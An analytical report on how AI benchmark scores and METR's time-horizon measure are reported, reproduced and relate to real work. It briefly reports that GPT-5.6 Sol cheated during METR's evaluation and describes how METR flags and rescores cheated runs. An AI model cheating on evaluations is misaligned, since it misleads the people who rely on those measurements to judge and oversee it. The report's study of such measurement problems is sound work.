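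On a new set of recent browser vulnerabilities, a 300-turn limit made an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look worse than it was. Sol scored 5.5% and Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times as high. OpenAI left the 5.5% in its table but deserves credit for explaining in a footnote that Sol had run into the turn limit, and that it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score is a little over three times that.

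### Do other people get the same scores?

Developers benefit from high scores, so a result is more convincing when someone else obtains it too. The table below compares figures for the same model and benchmark version.

| Model | Benchmark | Developer's own score | Score published by others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | AutomationBench | 41.4% | 41.4% (Anthropic) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 52.6% | 52.6% (OpenAI) |
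| Claude Fable 5.1 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 65.0% (OpenAI) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | FrontierCode 2.0 | 45.5% | 47.3% (Cognition) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 64.6% | 68.1% (Anthropic) |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% (ARC Prize Foundation, standard scaffold) |

The identical figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because two companies that test a model separately rarely get the same score to a tenth of a point. Probably one copied the other's number, or both took it from a leaderboard. Independent runs are better evidence. The OSWorld maintainers' score for Claude Fable 5 and CAIS's SWE-bench Pro score for Claude Opus 4.5 were each within a point of Anthropic's, but CAIS's scores for GPT-5.4 were three to seven points below OpenAI's. These cases suggest outsiders can reproduce developers' scores to within a few points when the scaffold suits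 the model.

Cognition reported a higher score for Opus 5.5 than Anthropic did, although Cognition owns FrontierCode and was promoting a competing model. It therefore probably wasn't trying to make a rival look bad. Its cost chart lists other developers' own coding tools, including Claude Code, so Cognition may have run Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

OpenAI and Anthropic published different Terminal-Bench-Science scores for GPT-6 Astra, and whether GPT-6.2 Astra set a record depends on which is used. In November, OpenAI claimed a new high for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine points above GPT-6 Astra. If the older model scored 68.1%, as in Anthropic's table, the new score is about 77%, which beats Mythos 5.2's 75.3%. The new score is only about 74% if the older model scored 64.6%, as in OpenAI's own September table. OpenAI may have retested GPT-6 Astra between September and November.

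On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models solve unfamiliar problems, the gap between Astra's scores comes from the scaffold. OpenAI says it changed two settings to match real use better and didn't tailor them to the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, also measured 99.9% with OpenAI's way of managing the model's memory, but considers the 62.7% from its standard scaffold the right figure for comparing models. Both organisations accept the two scores but disagree about which should be the headline figure.

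Scores can differ even more between benchmarks with similar names. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 69% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench-AA, its own version of AutomationBench. On the original, OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra, more than double Sol's 18.1%.

OpenAI also seems to have changed its September figures after launch. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gave Astra 57.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while OpenAI's page now lists 57.9% and 99.9%. Not every revision helped OpenAI. The software company Vellum, which copied OpenAI's coding table, listed Claude Fable 5 at 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and OpenAI's page now lists it at 44.5%. Readers comparing articles about the same launch can't easily tell why the figures differ. Epoch AI, by contrast, keeps a dated log of changes to its SWE-bench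 Verified set-up and notes whether each should affect scores.

A table can also mislead by leaving out a competitor. Astra's 74.1% was the highest DeepSWE score in OpenAI's comparison, 0.3 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Vellum points out that Meta had reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 earlier that week, and OpenAI's table has no column for Meta. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so a score near 74% has a standard error of about four points, and these differences are too small to show which model leads.

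### What should come with a score?

Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also report how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what was done to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report both scores. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

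Zhu and colleagues wrote their Agentic Benchmark Checklist mainly for people who build benchmarks. It covers whether a task requires the skill being tested, whether a pass means that the agent did the task, and how builders report results. Under the checklist, builders should report error margins and the scores of trivial agents, such as the silent one on tau-bench. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team runs the models itself, reports cost alongside accuracy, and shares records of the attempts.

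The announcements for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 meet some of these demands.

| Item | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark version or subset | Mostly given | Mostly given |
| Reasoning effort | Best of any setting | Highest, with exceptions marked |
| Who tested the rivals | Given for some benchmarks | Mostly not given |
| Error margins | None in the table | None in the table |
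| Time or cost per task | Time given for OSWorld 2.0 | Not in the table |
| Second score on newer tasks | Given for ExploitBench | Not in the table |

OpenAI's second score on ExploitBench is close to what Ganhotra asks for. Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen these flaws before, so it built a second set from recent vulnerabilities, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the new tasks may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible under the test's rules. Still, the 100% alone would have suggested that the model had no room to improve.

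Error margins would be among the easiest items to add, since a developer that knows the number of tasks can calculate a rough one in seconds. OpenAI and Anthropic give no reason for omitting them from these tables. A plausible reason is that, with margins shown, many record scores would no longer look clearly higher than earlier ones.

Internal benchmarks are harder to check. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI didn't give competitors' scores or describe how it had chosen or reviewed the tasks. By September it was including Claude models in some internal tests, though readers still can't examine the tasks. On database migration, for example, Astra scored 63.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.8%.

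Developers have good reason to keep tasks private, because published answers can end up in the next model's training data. They can still report the number of tasks, the scaffold and the error margin, and let an outside reviewer inspect a sample. The risk of leaking answers also doesn't justify OpenAI withholding its verdict on each SWE-bench task it audited, because the tasks and their solutions have been public for years.

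## What does METR's time horizon show, and can developers climb it?

METR keeps most of its tasks private and tests the models itself, so developers have less control over a model's time horizon than over the scores in their own release tables. They can still raise it by training models on similar tasks. The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, and the growth rate changes little when outsiders redo the statistics. The values for individual models are much less certain, especially in 2026, when the tasks started to become too easy for the best models.

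### How METR times people and tests models

METR first has to find out how long each task takes a person. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the AI critic Gary Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, in which a programmer has to process payments from different time zones and in different currencies without counting any twice. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and human experts need an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task.

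METR pays people to attempt most of the tasks, typically about four attempts per task. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task length, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR finds these testers mainly through its staff's professional networks. They need a degree from a leading university or more than three years of relevant experience, and must pass a qualifying task. They earn $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for posting the fastest time.

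The speed bonus makes the tasks look shorter than they are, and so does leaving out failed attempts, since the people who failed might have needed much longer. Using testers who lack the background knowledge of someone who does such work every day makes the tasks look longer. METR compares these testers to new hires or freelancers. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is very small and biased.

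METR has no valid human times for many of its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks. Measured times are rarer for long tasks, because few people will spend days on one. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 suite that METR put at eight hours or more, only five had measured times.

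METR first tries each AI model on a small practice set of tasks, where it picks a suitable scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. This makes a strong model less likely to do badly because of an unfamiliar scaffold, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on CORE-Bench. METR then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, has people check them, and changes the result if the model cheated. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

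### From success rates to a time horizon

Models succeed more often on tasks that people finish quickly. METR describes this relationship with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. METR fits the other two numbers, h and β, to the model's results. The 50% horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds as going from ten hours to twenty.

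In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) turns the formula around to give the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a flatter curve it is a much smaller fraction, because tasks have to be far shorter for the success rate to reach 80%.

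Claude Opus 4.5 is a good example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes. These two values imply a β of about 0.58, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by a third. The rest of the curve follows:

| Time a person needs | Opus 4.5's estimated chance of success |
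| --- | --- |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 10 hours | 39% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is close to meaningless, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring one properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, no better than that of older models, which The Decoder took as a sign that it was strong mainly on longer tasks. But METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that does better on very hard tasks gets a flatter curve, and its 80% horizon can fall even if it is no worse at short tasks. METR describes the 80% figure as "kind of an afterthought".

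Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and does not address reliability at all. This is true of the headline number, though the failures are less random than a coin toss. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data: a model's runs at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas the basic statistical model predicts about 60%. Someone who knows which tasks a model can do could therefore rely on it for those, but a new customer doesn't know which they are, and the time a task takes people is only a rough guide.

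### From the first paper to Time Horizon 1.1

METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025 and estimated that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. According to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, METR also noted that the horizon might have grown faster in 2024, doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this.

In January 2026 METR replaced the first set of tasks with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values were within the old margins of error. The doubling time for models released since 2024 was 89 days. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

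*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the main values as of April 2026. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
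| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added by METR) | Roughly 16 hours | Faster, Please! |

These numbers depend on the version of the task suite. METR puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes in its FAQ, while Lee's figure for the same model, from the newer suite, is three hours. A chart that mixed the two versions could make one developer's model look a third better than another's only because the tasks differed.

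### The ceiling of mid-2026

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were too hard for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee points out that this uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether the apparent speed-up in early 2026 was real.

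In *How to game the METR plot*, the LessWrong user shash42 (2025) argued that just 14 prompts had dominated the discussion of AI in 2025. These were presumably the few tasks of the length where the leading models differed. A comment on the post quotes a 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the uncertainty about this one model equals more than a year of progress.

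METR calculates these intervals by randomly resampling its own data. For each sample, it draws task families (groups of closely related tasks), then tasks, then attempts, and refits the curve to see how much the horizon changes. If only a few long tasks separate success from failure, some samples will include most of them and others hardly any, so the horizon estimates will vary widely. More runs on the same tasks would not narrow the intervals much, because a model usually gets the same result each time it attempts a task.

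When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Marcus replied that the suite still had plenty of headroom at an 80% success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos's 80% horizon at four hours, well within the range of the tasks. But METR derives the 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, so a lack of very hard tasks makes the 80% value less certain too.

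GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when METR assessed it in the summer, and its estimated 50% horizon depends on how METR counts the cheated runs. The three estimates are 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. Counting a cheated run as a failure lowers the estimate and counting it as a success raises it, so presumably those choices produced the lowest and highest values, and excluding the runs produced the middle one.

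The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so the two higher values are extrapolations beyond anything METR tested. Only the 11.3-hour value is within the range METR considers reliable, but it may be too low because it counts cheating as failure, and the model might have been able to do those tasks honestly. To find out, METR would have to get the model to attempt them again without cheating, since better statistics can't recover the missing information.

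### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update based on new tests of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in the second half of its title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new version, Time Horizon 2, adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks. The time horizon reportedly doubles about every 3.6 months.

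A doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with eightfold for the four-month doubling time that people often quoted before. The two doubling times differ by only 10%, which a change of tasks or models could easily explain, so the difference is weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence is firmer that the exponential trend continued after METR raised the ceiling. If the earlier growth had come only from a quirk of the old tasks, the new ones might have broken the pattern.

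The update also includes more open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which models remain weaker, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

If METR couldn't get reliable human times for most tasks of eight hours or more, it probably had even more trouble with tasks that take weeks. The horizons of the best models then depend heavily on experts' estimates of how long tasks take, and an expert who is wrong by a factor of two will double or halve a task's recorded length.

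### Is human time a good scale?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve fitted to the data.

The curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was almost flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and appear as equal rises on METR's chart.

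To check that they weren't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using a curve fitted to the other four. Their two versions predicted success better than METR's approach on all 12 of their measures, though most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Today's best models have horizons of many hours, so the correction matters more for earlier models' values than for the latest ones. GPT-4, at 4 minutes, was in the flat region, and o1, at 40 minutes, was just past it.

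The steady climb on METR's chart through 2023 and 2024 is probably real, even if "4 minutes" and "15 minutes" poorly describe the difference between two models. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the horizons from the ordinary straight-line method. Ignoring the flat region apparently makes some of the ordinary method's times wrong but leaves its estimates of underlying ability about right.

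Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, but they warn that there is no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same straight line. Horizons could rise sharply without much improvement in the models if difficulty hardly increases between, say, two-day and two-week tasks, or stall while models keep improving if it increases steeply. Time Horizon 2 extends to these longer tasks.

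### How much do errors in the human times matter?

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as known exactly, although that figure may be based on a few people's attempts or on a guess. In a second reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (November 2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation and also tried counting the failed human attempts.

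| What changed | Effect on the results |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainty in human times included | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Failed human attempts counted | Horizons 28–47% higher |
| All human times wrong by as much as testers typically differ | Horizons 2.3 times higher or lower |
| Any of the variations tried | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles too. That moves the whole line up on a log-scale chart without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. Only a percentage error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope.

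One such error may have occurred if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, who would have finished sooner than the others could. The long tasks would then look too short, and METR would be underestimating both the latest horizons and the speed of growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for more. The analysis is a blog post, and AI wrote nearly all the code, but the code is public and the main result agrees with what others have found. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* likewise points out that the trend is still exponential if other reasonable curves replace the logistic one.

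*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four match the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

### Can developers aim at the time horizon?

Developers would find it hard to train on the test tasks themselves because most have never been published, although METR has put some examples on GitHub. When METR uses an outside provider to run an open model, it requires one that keeps no data, so that the private tasks don't end up in someone's training set. The tasks could still leak, but their answers, unlike SWE-bench's, are not openly available.

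Selecting a checkpoint by its horizon would be just as hard, because METR runs the private test set itself, over a week or more.

Training on similar tasks is much easier. Developers know that METR's suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. Such tasks are also the best suited to reinforcement learning, and developers were already buying and building them by the thousand. In their post, shash42 recommends training on cybersecurity contests to improve the horizon. Contest puzzles are easy to turn into training tasks because they have a definite answer, often a hidden piece of text that proves the contestant broke in.

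A modest gain in success rate can double a model's time horizon. With a curve like Opus 4.5's, the horizon doubles if the odds of success rise by half at every task length, which means going from 50% to 60% on tasks at the old horizon. Cognition's SWE-2.1 improved by far more than that on a cybersecurity test after Cognition added cybersecurity to the training tasks. METR's test is different and broader, so the same training would have had a smaller effect there, but it could plausibly have moved the model months ahead on METR's chart.

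This also helps explain the exponential growth. According to shash42, a model's accuracy on HCAST, the largest group of tasks in METR's suite, is enough to predict the trend in horizons. On the logarithmic scale, similar gains in accuracy from one model to the next become repeated doublings of the horizon. Models really do complete longer tasks, but a developer who gains a few more points on this kind of task, by whatever method, will multiply its model's horizon.

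There is no good public evidence that any developer has trained a model specifically to raise its time horizon. The growth would look much the same if one had, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to train models on programming. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves differ. This is some evidence that developers have not merely tuned their models to METR's suite, but automatically graded training tasks may have driven progress in several of those fields at once.

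*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing. It attributes part of the faster pace since 2024 to developers scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, and says they can't keep doing so at the same rate. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown so far.

### What access do developers give METR?

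METR depends on the companies for early access to their models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its tests of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before their release. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR takes no money from the major AI companies but receives free computing credits from them, and that private philanthropies provide most of its funding.

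Once a model is on sale, METR can test it without the developer's help, so its dependence on developers probably affects when horizons are published more than their values. METR says it publishes an estimate whenever a model is public and it trusts the result. But it doesn't have the staff to test every model, which may be why its page still listed no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 in August 2026.

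The dependence is more serious when METR studies what happens inside a company. In November 2026 it published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, after four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the redactions frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The time horizon is easier to defend on this point because METR publishes much of its data, and outsiders have used it to redo the calculations.

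### How companies and forecasters use the horizon

Developers care about their models' time horizons even though they don't produce the estimates. The Indian Express writes that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores". A horizon is easier to grasp than a benchmark score because "12 hours" sounds like a day and a half of work, while few people outside the field know what 80% on SWE-bench Verified means. Witkin quotes a 2025 letter by Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who called METR's benchmark many people's "first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

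People with opposite aims have used the same chart. Investors have treated it as a reason to build more data centres. Nguyen and Fithian say that it also helped campaigns to slow AI development, including those of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Neither group has much reason to emphasise the chart's uncertainty, such as an interval that runs from 5 to 66 hours.

People often extrapolate time horizons beyond what has been measured. Naam describes a rule of thumb that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar calculation from Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the most powerful models available could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

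An estimate like this depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that the link between the index and the horizon in older models still holds for new ones, and the second is that human time still tracks difficulty at lengths where METR's first suites had almost no tasks. The estimate also doesn't measure performance on other kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

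## Do higher scores carry over to real work?

By November 2026, the best models could reportedly do benchmark tasks that take a person about a week. The same month, OpenAI reported that its agents failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both can be true because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic grader, while most paid work has to satisfy a person who may not have said exactly what they want. Studies of real work generally find that models are less useful than their scores suggest, but that newer models are more useful than older ones.

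### Would maintainers accept the patches?

SWE-bench's tests check whether a patch works. In a real project, a maintainer also has to be willing to add the patch to the code and support it for years. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers' decisions differ from the test results.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub much as they would review any contribution, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet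 4.5.

Maintainers also reject some human work, and they don't always agree with each other. To adjust for this, METR had them review 47 of the gold patches, which the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers accept on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Most of the changes were small, and the gold patches in the sample changed about 17 lines on average.

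The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 gold patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But a rough calculation from METR's averages gives a gap of 18 to 30 points across that range, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

METR made the test easier for the models by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a real project would normally require. Other features of the study counted against the models. The maintainers may have recognised some of the gold patches, and METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automated tests. It checked this assumption on failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one. OpenAI's audit a month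 earlier suggests that the tests reject correct work more often than that, in which case the true gap is a little smaller.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the issue or had bugs, and others broke something elsewhere in the project. Better tests could have caught these failures. Many of the rest worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench's tests don't measure code quality.

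Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. Maintainers accepted hardly any more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 had still made progress, because on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, maintainers now objected only to code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

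The tidier code is good evidence that the models were getting better at real programming, because a developer that cared only about the tests would have had no reason to improve it. Models with similar test scores can also differ in code quality. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests and Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

METR also asked whether the gap was widening. The models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test scores. METR calls the evidence for a widening gap weak, and five models are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

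METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Some problems, such as not following a project's naming style, are easy to fix, so many of the rejected patches may have been acceptable after one round of feedback. Better prompts might also have helped. The study shows that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided.

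Newer models may do better than the five in the study. The closest thing to an update is FrontierCode, which also applies maintainers' standards. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, far below the 96% or more that several models had reached on SWE-bench Verified. But FrontierCode's tasks are also much harder, so the stricter standard can account for only part of the difference.

### Do programmers work faster with AI?

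A patch that needs correcting may speed a programmer up or slow them down. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers were slower with AI, by 19% according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a second-hand summary. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them faster.

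The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainer study makes it a little less surprising. If half of the patches that pass the tests still need work, a developer has to read every patch closely, and someone who knows the project well may fix a small bug faster than they can check a model's fix.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR ran a follow-up, summarised in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but by then the effect of AI had become hard to measure because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. If developers stay out of a trial, or withhold the tasks they would hate to do by hand, the trial misses the cases where AI helps most and its results understate the benefit.

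METR has also tried to estimate time savings by using software to analyse transcripts of coding agents' work. This method doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it provides no comparison with people doing the same tasks without it. The follow-up therefore doesn't offer a dependable replacement for the 19% figure, which shouldn't be used to describe the tools of late 2026.

### Does the agent succeed every time?

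Having to check an agent's work is less of a problem if its failures are rare or predictable. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, if every attempt is independent and every task is equally hard.

Pass^8 measures how often an agent succeeds at the same task eight times in a row. For a given average success rate, it is higher when some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 60% chance on the other half averages 80%, and its pass^8 is about 51%, compared with 17% if it had an 80% chance on every task. A business that repeats the same few tasks all day can test the agent on each and hand over the ones it does reliably. But if a customer gives the agent eight different tasks picked at random, the chance that all eight succeed is still 17%, however the difficulty is spread.

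In the first tau-bench results, from 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% eight times in a row, a serious weakness in a customer-service agent. But if all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have passed only about 2% eight times in a row, so it must have handled some kinds of request quite dependably.

Reliability was still a weak point on long tasks in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 long software tasks at least some of the time, but only four reliably. METR estimated that each of the 19 would take a person more than eight hours. For a manager deciding whether to stop checking the model's work, the number of tasks it solved reliably is the more relevant result.

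More recently, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.5% on AA-AnalystAgent, which gives credit for a question only if the agent answers it correctly in all five attempts. Astra therefore got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once. If the questions were all equally hard, an agent would need to be right 91% of the time to get this score. The questions have definite answers, so the result doesn't show that agents had become equally dependable on day-long programming tasks.

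### Private code and research tasks inside AI companies

Most companies want agents to work on code that outsiders have never seen. Scale AI tested agents on such code when it introduced SWE-bench Pro in 2025. The benchmark included 276 tasks made from start-ups' private code, as well as public tasks. The best score was 23.3% on the public set and 17.8% on the private one. The gap is only twice its standard error, so chance can't be ruled out. If the gap is real, the models may have done better on the public projects because their training data included them, or the start-ups' code may have been harder to work with.

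OpenAI has published more recent figures on its own staff's use of agents for research tasks in a private code base. It groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need. According to OpenAI, the agents' success rates rose considerably between March and October 2026 in both groups it highlights. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those rates with METR's time-horizon formula, using the logarithmic midpoint of each group's time range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

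| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish METR tasks that take a person about one working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the benchmark figure is 18 times the one implied by OpenAI's data.

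In November 2026, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* put the real 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which had published similar data for a single period. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as high, respectively. Naam considers such gaps proof that the famous charts are "badly misleading".

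OpenAI's published success rates are compatible with his 16 minutes, as the table shows. That agreement doesn't justify much confidence, though, because the calculation extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% or 37% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes or just under 10 minutes, respectively.

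Naam's benchmark figure of about nine hours is also an estimate, which he derived from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last 80% horizon he cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his OpenAI figure, which is still a large gap but less than half the one he reports.

The two kinds of horizon also measure task length by different people's working times. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while OpenAI presumably has its own researchers in mind. Naam mentions that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If so, a task that counts as 20 hours for METR might count as two hours at OpenAI, and most of the 18-fold gap would disappear. The messiness of the work could easily explain the rest.

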